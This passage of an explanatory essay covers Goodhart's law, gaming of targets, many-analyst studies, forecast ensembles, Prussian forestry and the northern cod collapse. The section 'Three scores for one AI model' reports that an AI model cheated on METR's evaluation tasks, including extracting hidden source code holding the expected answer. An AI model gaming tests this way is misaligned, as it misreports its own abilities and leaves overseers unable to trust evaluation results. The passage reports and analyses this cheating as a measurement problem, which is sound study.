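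A score can also mislead for reasons other than gaming. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks scored by hidden tests. The company found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks, which raises scores even if nobody intended to cheat. It also examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions.

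The faulty tests are measurement error, because they would reject correct solutions even if no company cared about its score. Repairing them would not remove the leaked tasks, and writing new tasks would not stop a model from tampering with the tests. Chicago's exam also had a leak. The district used only three versions between 1993 and 2000, so teachers had probably seen the questions before, and some could have taught them to students without altering any answer sheets.

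### Making a measure harder to game

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes several ways to make metrics harder to game and discusses the drawbacks of each. It reports no trials of these methods, so evidence about them has to come from studies done for other purposes.

The most familiar remedy is to use *several measures*. If a school's rating depends only on reading and arithmetic, the school is under pressure to drop science and art, and even a crude measure of those subjects reduces that pressure. But adding measures means collecting more data and makes it less clear what staff should concentrate on. The measures also need to have different weaknesses. Manheim points out that testing more subjects is no protection if people cheat on tests, and Jacob and Levitt found that classrooms with cheating in one subject were much more likely to have cheating in others. Choi and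 colleagues' experiments found less surrogation when pay depended on several measures, but the managers in those experiments had no chance to falsify the measures.

*Secrecy* prevents people from aiming at the details of a measure, provided they understand the goal well enough to work towards it anyway. People tend to work out the measure as they see who gets rewarded, and staff may regard a secret standard as unfair. In Chicago, teachers did not know that anyone would analyse patterns of answers. This mattered because when Jacob and Levitt simulated cheating with scattered changes instead of a changed block, their method caught only 34 per cent of the classes in which half the pupils had six changed answers.

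*Randomisation* leaves part of the measure to chance. Suppose an exam will cover one of four topics. Teachers who know which topic it is have a reason to teach only that one. If the school instead draws the topic by lot after the teaching is done, an hour spent on any topic has a one-in-four chance of counting, and a teacher who dislikes risk will cover all four. But the expected reward for each hour is a quarter of what it was, so the school must pay four times as much per mark to keep the same incentive. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer found a similar trade-off. In their mathematical model, uncertainty about which task would count led to more balanced effort but exposed workers to more risk. Manheim adds that people may resent rewards that depend on luck.

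An institution can also use random selection to check its own measure. San Diego's working group has proposed a "Math Index" that would estimate each applicant's probability of needing a remedial course from their grades, courses and high school. If staff reject applicants with a poor index, they cannot find out whether those applicants would have coped. The working group therefore suggests admitting a small random sample without using the index, which campus rules allow for up to 2 per cent of admissions. The drawback is that some of these students may struggle.

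An organisation can also *choose the measure afterwards*, for example by waiting until the end of the year to set the weights or to discard a figure that someone has manipulated. This gives people less reason to manipulate any one figure, but they learn only afterwards what counted, and whoever sets the weights can favour friends. Manheim suggests giving the choice to an outsider, or announcing a random procedure in advance and running it at the end. None of the studies of schools and hospitals tested this method against a measure fixed beforehand.

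Manheim suggests setting a standard instead of asking for as much as possible. In principle, this removes the pressure once people reach the standard, but anyone who narrowly misses it can gain a lot from a small falsification. The English targets were standards of this kind, and the ambulance services altered response times to get under eight minutes.

In both Chicago and England, the people under pressure also kept the records. One reader of Davies's newsletter argues that a central bank, similarly, should not compile the inflation figures the public uses to judge it. Having someone else keep the records costs money but requires no secrecy or randomness, and the supervised retest in Chicago shows that it can work.

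### Indicators that prompt an investigation

Davies argues in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* that worrying about Goodhart's law is often a sign of managing too closely. He would prefer to agree with a unit on what it should produce and what it may spend, then let it decide how. He thinks outputs and inputs cannot be gamed because they are not proxies for anything. This is too strong, because staff in England altered waiting-time figures even though a waiting time is close to being an output, since patients care directly about how long they wait. The reader who made the point about central banks also notes that officials can count only the smallpox cases that someone detects or reports.

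Davies accepts that few managers can rely on a unit they trust completely. For the others, he endorses advice from a summary that the AI model Claude wrote for Jennifer Pahlka, an American writer on government. The summary recommends using overlapping measures, replacing them regularly, and treating a bad figure as a reason to investigate rather than to reward or punish.

Supervised retests can reveal which of an indicator's flags are false alarms. Suppose staff cheat in 50 of 1,000 classrooms, and an indicator flags 60 per cent of those classrooms and 2 per cent of the rest. It flags 30 classrooms where staff cheated and 19 where they did not, so a district that punished on the indicator alone would be wrong nearly two times in five. Retesting the 49 flagged classrooms would resolve most of these cases and cost far less than retesting all 1,000, but it would miss the other 20 classrooms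 where staff cheated.

Chicago followed roughly this procedure, but the district still punished staff. It dismissed six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon. If an investigation can lead to dismissal, staff still have a reason to avoid triggering one, and a teacher who knew how the method worked could have scattered the altered answers to avoid detection.

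A field experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken, published in 2007, tested the effect of audits in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4 per cent to certainty cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points, measured against independent engineers' estimates of what each road should have cost. With audits certain, more of the paid work went to relatives of local officials, which the audits were less likely to catch. No indicator triggered the audits, so the experiment supports investigating but does not show how well an indicator can direct it.

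Organisations may also find it hard to use a measure only for diagnosis. Manheim gives the example of a phonics check for six-year-olds in England, which researchers had found useful for identifying children at risk of reading problems. The government soon began judging schools and teachers by the results, which gave them a reason to raise scores whether or not the children read better.

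## Studies that compare many analysts and many models

Disputes about targets in schools and hospitals often depend on how researchers analysed the records. Published studies seldom show how much the analysis matters, because two teams that disagree have usually also used different data. In a many-analyst study, organisers give independent teams the same data and the same question, let each team choose its own method, and compare the answers. Because the data are the same, any differences come from what the analysts did. The spread of answers indicates how much a reader of a single study relies on one team's interpretation.

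### Red cards, brain scans and blue tits

Silberzahn and colleagues (*Many Analysts, One Data Set*, 2018) asked 29 teams to use the same data to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered about 2,000 players in four European leagues and the referees they had met during their careers. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Players get about 4 red cards per 1,000 appearances. If that were the rate for light-skinned players, the rate for dark-skinned players would be about 5 by the median estimate and nearly 12 by the highest.

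Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine found no significant effect. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs readily explained the differences in their results.

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had made risky decisions. Each team answered yes or no to nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams processed the scans in the same way. The share of teams reporting support was 84 per cent for one hypothesis and 21 per cent for another. On average across the hypotheses, about a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority.

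Differences in software, the amount of smoothing and the method of correcting for multiple tests explained part of this variation. Some teams had closely matching brain maps midway through the analysis but gave different final answers, so part of the disagreement arose later, when each team had to turn its map into a yes-or-no answer.

For *Same data, different analysts* (2025), Gould, Fraser and colleagues recruited more than 170 teams of ecologists and evolutionary biologists and set two questions. For the first, teams estimated how competition with siblings affected the growth of blue tit chicks, using data from an experiment in an Oxfordshire wood where researchers had moved chicks between nests to make some broods larger and others smaller. For the second, teams estimated how grass cover affected the number of eucalyptus seedlings, using surveys of 351 plots in Victoria, Australia.

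The table converts the estimates to ordinary correlations and counts each team's written conclusion.

| | Blue tits | Eucalyptus |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest estimate | −0.91 to 0.36 | Almost −1 to 0.37 |
| Average estimate | −0.34 | −0.09 |
| Teams that concluded the relationship was negative | 64 | 18 |
| Teams that concluded there was none | 5 | 31 |
| Teams that concluded it was positive | 0 | 6 |
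| Teams that reported mixed results | 5 | 8 |

The teams analysing the blue tit data disagreed about the size of the effect but mostly agreed on its direction. The teams analysing the eucalyptus data disagreed about whether there was a relationship at all, although a few extreme values account for most of the range of estimates. Gould and colleagues checked whether the estimates far from the average came from teams that had chosen unusual variables or received poor ratings from reviewers. They found no strong relationship with either, so a reader could not have spotted the outlying results by judging the methods.

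### Immigration and social policy

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, tried hardest to explain why results differed between teams. They asked 73 teams to test the claim that immigration reduces public support for government social policies, using surveys from 31 countries. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models with usable results. About 25 per cent of the estimates were negative and statistically significant, in line with the claim. Another 17 per cent were positive and significant, and the rest were not significant. Some teams drew separate conclusions about the number of immigrants and the rate of arrival, which made 89 conclusions in total. The teams rejected the claim in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in the other 12 that the data could not test it.

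The organisers then recorded every choice behind every model and tried to predict the results from the 107 choices that at least three teams shared, such as which countries to include. These choices explained 2.6 per cent of the variance in the estimates, and the researchers' expertise and attitudes explained at most another 1.2 per cent. The way the organisers had grouped the teams explained a little more, which left 95.2 per cent unexplained. Breznau and colleagues attribute the rest to idiosyncratic choices too small for anyone to notice.

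Their own benchmark gives a reason to doubt this explanation. They generated 2,304 models by computer from 23 known decisions, which explained only about 16 per cent of the variance. These models contained no unnoticed decisions, so much of the remaining 84 per cent probably came from the way known choices combine. For example, leaving out one country might raise the estimate for pensions and lower it for health care, with an average effect of about zero. Breznau and colleagues did look for such combinations, but with 71 teams they could test only a few at a time.

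Other researchers doubt that the results varied much. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, calculated that 90 per cent of the estimates lay within 0.037 standard deviations of zero. In a survey this large, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant, so counting significant results can make similar estimates appear to conflict. Mathur and colleagues also argue that much of the remaining spread may be statistical error. Teams with the same data can differ by chance if they use different parts of it, such as different years or survey questions.

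Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams tested several hypotheses. They had at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, and a country's attitude to pensions need not change in the same way as its attitude to unemployment benefit. Much of the variation was also between models from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than find the best test of the claim.

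Mathur and colleagues argue persuasively that the effect is small, since the estimates from nearly every model are close to zero. But the analyses still reached conflicting conclusions, and a minister who had commissioned one at random would have had about a one in four chance of being told that the evidence supported the claim. Breznau and colleagues also found that the share of a team's tests that favoured its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions. Teams with similar results therefore interpreted them differently, and reporting the size of each effect would give readers a chance to notice this.

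### One hundred published claims

The organisers of these studies may have picked questions that were likely to divide analysts. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reduced this risk by drawing a random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts reanalysed one claim from each study, for a total of 504 reanalyses.

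Only 34 per cent of the new effect sizes were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, but 74 per cent of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion. Another 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect. Readers of a typical paper can therefore trust the direction of its main result more than its size.

All the reanalysts reached the original conclusion on 34 of the 100 claims. If each analyst had the same 74 per cent chance of agreeing with the original conclusion on every claim, five analysts would all agree with it only about 22 per cent of the time, so some claims hold up better than others. In experiments, 47 per cent of claims held up in every reanalysis, compared with 27 per cent in observational studies. This difference fits the contrast between the blue tits and the eucalyptus, since an experimenter who has already made the groups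 comparable leaves analysts fewer decisions.

These figures may be too favourable. The project left out studies whose data the organisers could not obtain or whose original results they could not reproduce. The analysts had also seen the original paper, which may have drawn them towards its method, though some may have wanted to find something new.

### Whether the teams answered the same question

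Two sociologists reanalysed the red-card data and attributed most of the disagreement to a vague question. They found that the teams had interpreted it in at least four ways. Some teams compared how often dark-skinned and light-skinned players got red cards. Most tried to isolate racial bias by adjusting for differences such as a player's position. Others looked for the combination of variables that best predicted red cards, and a few tried unorthodox techniques to widen the range of results.

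Analysts with different aims can reach different answers that are all correct. Suppose that dark-skinned players were more often defenders, and that defenders committed more fouls. A simple comparison would show that dark-skinned players got more red cards, while an estimate of bias could show that referees treated everyone alike.

To test their explanation, the sociologists settled on the question about bias and listed the defensible ways of answering it. They could leave out a player's age or include it as a straight line or a curve, and they had the same three options for height and for weight. They also had three options for position, three for club or country, and two for the player's record of victories. Combining these options gives 486 models. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the original 1.31, but the standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the 29 teams.

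The comparison somewhat favours their explanation, because they decided which choices counted as defensible, and a shorter list would nearly always narrow the spread. The ten original teams that had clearly set out to measure bias provide better evidence, because they chose their own methods. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10, so an unclear question probably caused much of the spread in this study.

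Ambiguity in the research question cannot explain all disagreements between analysts. The brain-imaging teams had to say whether activity in a named region was significant, a question that leaves less room for interpretation, and they still disagreed. The quality of the analysis may also matter in some cases. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a many-analyst study in epidemiology, cites a finding that the red-card teams whose methods their peers trusted most had the most similar results. Gould and colleagues found no such pattern in ecology.

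A vague question can also mislead people who act on the answer. A football association that reads "dark-skinned players get more red cards" might retrain its referees, although the analysts had not adjusted for players' positions. Researchers can avoid this by stating exactly what quantity they want to estimate before they choose a model.

### Multiverse analysis and sensitivity auditing

The 486 models are an example of *multiverse analysis*, in which one team lists the reasonable options at each step, runs every combination and reports all the results. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, Silberzahn's team recommends this or a similar method to researchers who lack the resources to recruit many analysts.

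A multiverse analysis can also show which choices affect the result most. In the red card analysis, the most influential choice was whether to adjust for a player's club. Adjusting lowered the odds ratio by 0.12 on average. If clubs teach different styles of play, an estimate of bias should adjust for them. But if top clubs avoid players who collect red cards, adjusting for the club would distort the estimate. Readers can then use what they know about football to debate this one decision.

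The effect was statistically significant in about 68 per cent of the 486 models, but this share is not a probability, just as a share of scenarios is not a probability in robust decision making. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that multiverse analysis assumes every version of the analysis is correct, so a poor option counts as much as a good one. Gould and colleagues note that the team's knowledge and biases also determine which versions are included.

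All 486 models gave estimates in the same direction, but they could all be wrong because the data did not include each player's minutes on the pitch or number of fouls. The sociologists calculated that a missing factor with a correlation of only about 0.1 with skin tone and 0.05 with red cards would make a typical result non-significant. They thought such factors probably existed and doubted that better data would show any racial bias.

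An ordinary sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs and records how much the output changes. *Sensitivity auditing*, which Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed in 2013, also examines how the model comes to influence policy. An auditor looks for unstated assumptions, checks whether the modellers understated their uncertainty to get a precise answer, and asks who chose the question and whether it was the right one.

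An auditor of the red-card study could have noticed that the data recorded each player's club and position in 2014, even though the player might have received the cards years earlier at another club. Analysts could not have discovered this by trying different combinations of the recorded variables. But auditing depends heavily on the auditor's judgement, and a hostile auditor can find a questionable assumption in any model. Auditing works best when the auditor also estimates how much each assumption could change the decision.

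### Three scores for one AI model

A single choice about scoring can matter more than all the others. METR's "50 per cent time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR published three estimates:

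| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how the rules can produce such different results. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, solving 4 honestly, failing 6 and cheating on 10. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent if those attempts are left out, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Only the last two figures depend on assumptions about how the model would have done without cheating. Leaving the 10 attempts out assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on the others, and counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved them all honestly.

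METR considers none of the three estimates robust, because the result depends so heavily on how its staff detect and treat cheating. A horizon of over 270 hours is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate runs from 13 hours to more than five working years.

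The usual rule gives the lowest estimate, but it is not the most cautious one for someone worried about dangerous capabilities, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR therefore relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not far beyond other leading systems. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR published all three estimates, so readers could see that the result depends on the rule, which they could not have seen from the usual figure of 11.3 hours alone.

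### Forecasters with one big idea and with many

Reporting several interpretations makes uncertainty visible, but people who use several do not necessarily make better judgements. Researchers can test whether they do by using forecasts, which can later be compared with what happened. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts gave probabilities for outcomes such as whether a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same.

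Tetlock used a questionnaire to place the experts on a scale from "hedgehogs", who explain most events by one big idea, to "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily admit exceptions. He borrowed the names from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field, perhaps because they knew enough to explain away evidence against their theory.

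Hedgehogs also gave more extreme probabilities, which occasionally made them look brilliant. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 60 per cent of the time, and that a fox gives each a probability of 0.6 and a hedgehog 0.9. A common measure of error, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. When the event happens, the hedgehog scores 0.01 and the fox 0.16, so someone who remembers only the hits will trust the hedgehog more. When it doesn't happen, the hedgehog scores 0.81 and the fox 0.36. Over many forecasts the hedgehog averages 0.33 and the fox 0.24, so the fox is the better forecaster.

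The comparison does not prove that using many ideas makes forecasts more accurate, because Tetlock did not assign people to a style of thinking, and foxes may have differed in other ways, such as being more careful. A later forecasting tournament funded by the American government provides some experimental evidence. Its organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to a short training course that included advice to look at a question from several perspectives. The course improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent, but it also taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, so it is unclear which advice helped.

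Formal statistical models that extrapolated from past data easily beat both foxes and hedgehogs. For many of Tetlock's questions, one simple model applied consistently did better than a flexible expert with many theories.

### Combined forecasts of COVID-19

Institutions can also combine the forecasts of separate models, as developers do with ensembles of reward models. The advantage is easiest to calculate with a simple average and squared errors, for which

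(error of the average)² = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

The average is therefore never worse than a typical forecast, and its advantage is largest when the forecasts differ widely. It can still be worse than the best forecast. The table gives invented forecasts of weekly deaths in two situations where the true figure is 1,200.

| | Forecasts | Average | Error of average | Smallest individual error |
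|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in both directions | 800; 1,000; 1,500 | 1,100 | 100 | 200 |
| All too low | 700; 800; 900 | 800 | 400 | 300 |

In the first situation, the average is more accurate than every model. In the second, the models agree more closely, but the average is much further from the truth, and one model is more accurate than it.

Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) studied forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States from April 2020 to October 2021. More than 90 research groups sent forecasts to a shared hub, which combined them each week, taking the median for most of the period. Cramer's team compared the combined forecast with forecasts from 27 models whose groups had submitted regularly. About two-thirds of these models did better than a naive forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level. The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate, while individual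 models did well in some places and months and badly in others.

Some individual models produced the best forecast more often than the combination did. But to benefit from this, an official would have had to know in advance which model to trust, and a model's good record in one wave of the pandemic did not reliably predict its performance in the next. In a similar project covering 32 European countries, Katharine Sherratt and colleagues (2023) found that the combination did better than 91 per cent of the individual models' forecasts of deaths and 83 per cent of their forecasts of cases.

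Deaths are easier to forecast a few weeks ahead than cases, because most of the people who will die are already infected, while many of the infections that will become cases have not yet happened. Velma Lopez and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts for the United States from 24 teams. Combined forecasts again did best overall. But while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, the forecasters' 95 per cent intervals contained the true number less than half the time.

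The models failed at the same time, when hospitals most needed a warning. Most of them relied on recent reported cases, which contain little information about a new variant or a sudden change in behaviour. Combining more models of this kind would not have added that information. Other data, such as genetic sequencing of samples or traces of the virus in sewage, might have helped.

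## Historical cases and incident reports

Case histories can show how a decision went wrong, but not how often that happens, because people write up failures more readily than successes. Suppose 1,000 agencies each manage something by a single measure, and 50 of them fail badly. If historians describe half of the failures and one in fifty of the successes, readers will find 25 failures and 19 successes, and may conclude that single measures usually fail, although only 5 per cent did.

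### German forestry and the timber tables

The political scientist James Scott opens *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with the forests of Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials there cared mainly about annual timber revenue. They had divided forests into equal plots and cut one a year, but the plots held very different amounts of wood. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann therefore sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail of the matching colour in every tree, then used the number left in the boxes to work out how many trees of each size the plot contained. Mathematicians calculated the wood yield of a standard tree of each size, and foresters could then estimate a whole forest's timber from tables.

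The tables let officials count and manage a forest from an office, which Scott calls *legibility*. Foresters then made the forest itself resemble the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted trees of one age and often one species, usually Norway spruce or Scots pine, in straight rows. The first crop of spruce was very profitable. Scott reports that problems became obvious only after foresters had planted the second crop, about a century later, and he quotes an estimate that pure spruce stands lost 20 to 30 per cent of their production over two or three generations.

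The account describes two different losses. Villagers lost grazing, fodder, food and medicines as soon as the old forest was gone, however well the spruce grew, and the timber figures had never included these. The later fall in timber, if it happened, would have been a loss even to a state that cared only about timber. It would have come from mistakenly interpreting the forest as a store of timber whose soil stayed the same whatever people planted.

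Evidence for the second loss is weaker than Scott's account suggests. The forester Wiedemann made the first serious report in 1923, describing poor growth in second and third crops of spruce in Saxony. Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, attributes much of that decline to planting spruce on unsuitable sites. *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), adds that later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. The same forestry researcher appears to have written both, so they are not independent opinions. According to the FAO review, most comparisons between successive crops began because someone was worried about yields, so the older literature may over-represent problem areas.

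Plantations elsewhere suggest that how people treat the soil matters more than the number of species. In South Australia, the second crop of Monterey pine grew about 30 per cent less than the first. Researchers traced most of the fall to weeds and to burning, which destroyed organic matter. After foresters changed how they handled both and planted better stock, the second and third crops outgrew the first. In Swaziland, Evans followed three crops of another pine on the same plots. On most of the land the third crop did at least as well as the second, although the plantation was an unfertilised monoculture. Chinese fir did much worse. People removed nearly all the leaves, bark and branches from the land, and growth reportedly fell by about 10 per cent in the second crop and by up to a further 40 per cent in the third.

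Using Central Europe's oldest experimental forest plots, Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014), in *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, found that spruce and beech stands were adding 10 to 30 per cent more volume than in 1960, mainly because of warmer weather and longer growing seasons. This rules out a general collapse in growth, but spruce could still have damaged the soil. If soil damage cut growth by 20 per cent while the climate raised it by 30 per cent, a stand would still grow 4 per cent faster than its predecessor.

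The evidence for damage to the soil is stronger. Axer, Kluckow and Wagner (2022), in *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century*, cite many studies showing that topsoil under spruce and pine became more acidic and lost some of its available nutrients. But they cite only Wiedemann's 1923 report for the claim that growth then declined. They also describe widespread losses to storms and insects in large stands of a single age and species.

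Scott's argument has held up best on those losses. According to Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025), the volume of spruce standing in German forests fell by 17 per cent between 2012 and 2022. The article attributes the decline to climate change, and *Forest growth in Europe shows diverging large regional trends* likewise describes severe droughts that increasingly interrupt otherwise faster growth. But the volume of pine rose over the same ten years, although German foresters had planted pine in monocultures too. Planting a single species is therefore not enough to explain the loss, which also depends on the species and where it grows.

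Planting pure spruce could still have been a sensible choice for someone who wanted wood. In *Diversity and Productivity in Forests* (2005), Pretzsch gives the example of a site where a hectare of pure spruce produces 800 tonnes of dry matter and pure beech 480. An even mixture in which neither species affects the other would produce 640, a fifth less than pure spruce. If storms and beetles destroy a share q of the spruce and leave the beech undamaged, pure spruce yields 800(1 − q) and the mixture yields 400(1 − q) + 240. The mixture therefore yields more only if more than 40 per cent of the spruce is lost. That threshold would be lower if the surviving beech grew into the gaps, and higher if the owner could sell the damaged spruce.

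Pretzsch seems to contradict this in Innovations Report's *Forest Management Yields Higher Productivity through Biodiversity*, where he says that timber growth falls as the number of species falls. The two statements may be compatible. A mixture that produced 700 tonnes would exceed the 640 expected from its parts, which makes diversity look productive, but it would still produce less than the 800 from pure spruce.

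Historians also object that Scott makes foresters sound more united than they were. Georg Ludwig Hartig, whom many regard as the founder of forestry science, recommended in 1804 converting mixed woods of conifers and broadleaved trees into pure stands. In 1828 his contemporary Heinrich Cotta called the wish for pure stands everywhere a harmful prejudice and argued that mixed stands suffered less from insects and storms. Jönsson (2024), in *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures*, notes that German foresters were warning of disease and poor soil under monocultures by the 1880s. He focuses on Henrik Hesselman, a Swedish forestry scientist who favoured mixed forests in much of the country because he wanted the largest possible yield. Hesselman thought that "rational" forestry had to begin with the soil of each site, and he called the pure conifer plantations on old beech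 land in southern Sweden "abominations".

In the 1920s, some foresters in the Ore Mountains of Saxony also acted on these doubts. They planted small groups of beech among the spruce, hoping that beech litter would restore the soil and that young beech would spread. Almost a century later, Axer and colleagues found better humus up to about 40 metres from the centre of a group and young beech up to 69 metres from the parent trees. Their study covered only six sites and did not measure whether the spruce grew faster, but it does show that foresters tested a rival interpretation of their own forests.

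The state was also less powerful than in the usual account. Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, point out that no central administration ran Germany's forests except under the Nazis and in East Germany. They also describe how Europe's forest area shrank for centuries and then grew again after modern forestry began, a change that came early in the German states. The foresters would count as successful if judged by forest area.

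Scott concedes much of this. He writes that he uses forestry as a metaphor, that nobody fully carried out the plan, and that the new forests reversed a decline in the supply of wood. Retellings tend to drop these qualifications. In a blog post on legibility in government, Thea Snow writes that "ecosystem collapse" followed the first crop, but gives no figures. A reader who knew only this version would conclude that simplifying a forest destroys it, which the yield records do not support.

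### Northern cod

Canada closed the cod fishery off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland in July 1992, after nearly five centuries of fishing. Foreign trawlers had taken most of a record catch of about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. In 1977 Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles, and government scientists expected the stock to recover. They advised quotas that would remove about a fifth of the fishable cod each year. The stock shrank by well over 90 per cent between the early 1960s and the closure, which put about 30,000 people out of work.

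Nobody can count cod directly, so scientists estimated the stock from records of past catches and checked the estimate against two indicators. One was the commercial catch rate, the amount of fish large trawlers caught per hour. The other was a research survey, in which a government ship trawled at randomly chosen places every autumn. For much of the 1980s, the trawlers' catch rates suggested that the stock was growing.

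Catch rates stayed high because cod gather in dense shoals and trawler captains look for the shoals. In a simplified example, 100 patches of sea each hold enough cod for a trawler to catch 10 tonnes an hour. The stock then falls by 80 per cent, and the remaining cod crowd into 20 patches at the same density as before. Captains with sonar and years of experience find those patches and still catch 10 tonnes an hour. A research ship that visits the 100 patches at random now averages 2 tonnes an hour, which matches the fall in the stock. George Rose and David Kulka showed in 1999 that something close to this had happened off Newfoundland. As the stock declined, fish and boats concentrated in a smaller area, and catch rates there went up.

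Goodhart's law applied because the scientists had chosen an indicator, the catch rate, that the captains were working hard to raise. The captains were doing their job and had no wish to deceive anyone, but each improvement in nets, sonar or knowledge of the grounds weakened the link between catch rates and the number of fish.

The survey gave a lower reading, but it was erratic. If the research ship in the example visits 10 of the 100 patches each year, it will find cod in two of them on average. About one year in nine, it will find cod in four or more, and the resulting estimate will be at least twice the true stock. The real survey produced an unusually high estimate in 1986, just as doubts were growing, and scientists who expected a recovery had a reason to believe it.

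Inshore fishers, who worked from small boats near the coast, provided the other contrary evidence. They used mostly stationary traps and nets and waited for cod to arrive each summer. They could not follow the shoals, so their catches reflected how many fish reached the shore. In the mid-1980s those catches fell, and many fishers reported that the cod were smaller. Their association commissioned a review from three biologists at Memorial University of Newfoundland, Derek Keats, Donald Steele and John Green, who argued in 1986 that the government had overestimated the stock.

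The official assessment prevailed for several reasons. The trawler data were plentiful and already numerical, whereas the inshore reports came from hundreds of harbours in no standard format. Officials also attributed the poor inshore catches to cold water keeping the cod offshore, which was plausible because temperature affects where cod go and inshore catches had varied before. A single government department produced the assessment, and its optimistic numbers suited both the companies that had invested in trawlers and the ministers who had promised jobs. Ministers received the advice as a single estimate, and Stirling says experts should not give advice in that form.

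The quota compounded the error. If scientists believe there are 1 million tonnes of cod and recommend catching a fifth, the quota is 200,000 tonnes. If the true stock is 500,000 tonnes, the fleet removes 40 per cent of it. The next year's stock is smaller, but the trawler data don't show the decline as long as catch rates hold up.

In early 1989 the department's scientists revised their estimates sharply downwards and found that fishing had been taking about twice the intended share. Keeping to the original target would have required a quota of about 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's, but the government set it at 235,000. A panel under Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University, largely confirmed the revision in 1990 and criticised the earlier reliance on commercial catch rates. From 1989 onwards a misleading indicator was no longer the problem, because ministers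 had a better estimate and chose not to follow it, judging that the immediate consequences would be too severe.

Biologists still disagree about how much cold water contributed to the collapse. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing was enough to explain it, while others think that natural deaths also rose in unusually cold water around 1990. The commercial catch rate would have been misleading in either case. But this case doesn't show how often fishers' warnings are wrong. Fishers elsewhere have warned of declines that did not happen, and it is easy to see in hindsight that these warnings were right. Canada ended the moratorium in June 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes.

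### Managing a fishery as an experiment

Fisheries scientists had already developed a method for situations like this. C. S. Holling and colleagues published *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* in 1978, and Holling's collaborator Carl Walters set out the mathematics in 1986. In *adaptive management*, managers use several models of the stock that fit the records and treat each decision as a test of them. In the passive form, they follow the best current model and update it as results arrive. In the active form, they deliberately vary the fishing, for example by closing one area and leaving another open, so that the models make different predictions.

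Varying the fishing helps distinguish between explanations, as the lottery does for tutoring. Suppose cod are scarce inshore because of cold water in one model, and because trawlers have removed them in another. Both models fit a decade of falling inshore catches. Closing some offshore grounds for several years would mean losing the catch there, but it would separate the models, since more cod should reach the nearby coast if the second is right.

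On Australia's North West Shelf, Keith Sainsbury and colleagues carried out one of the best-known trials. Valuable fish there had given way to less valuable ones as trawling increased, and the researchers had four explanations that fit the records. From the mid-1980s, the authorities closed some zones to trawlers and left another open. The valuable fish increased in the closed zones and continued to decline in the open one. This favoured the explanation that trawl nets were tearing up the sponges and other seabed growth where those fish lived. The authorities then restricted trawling and allowed more trap fishing.

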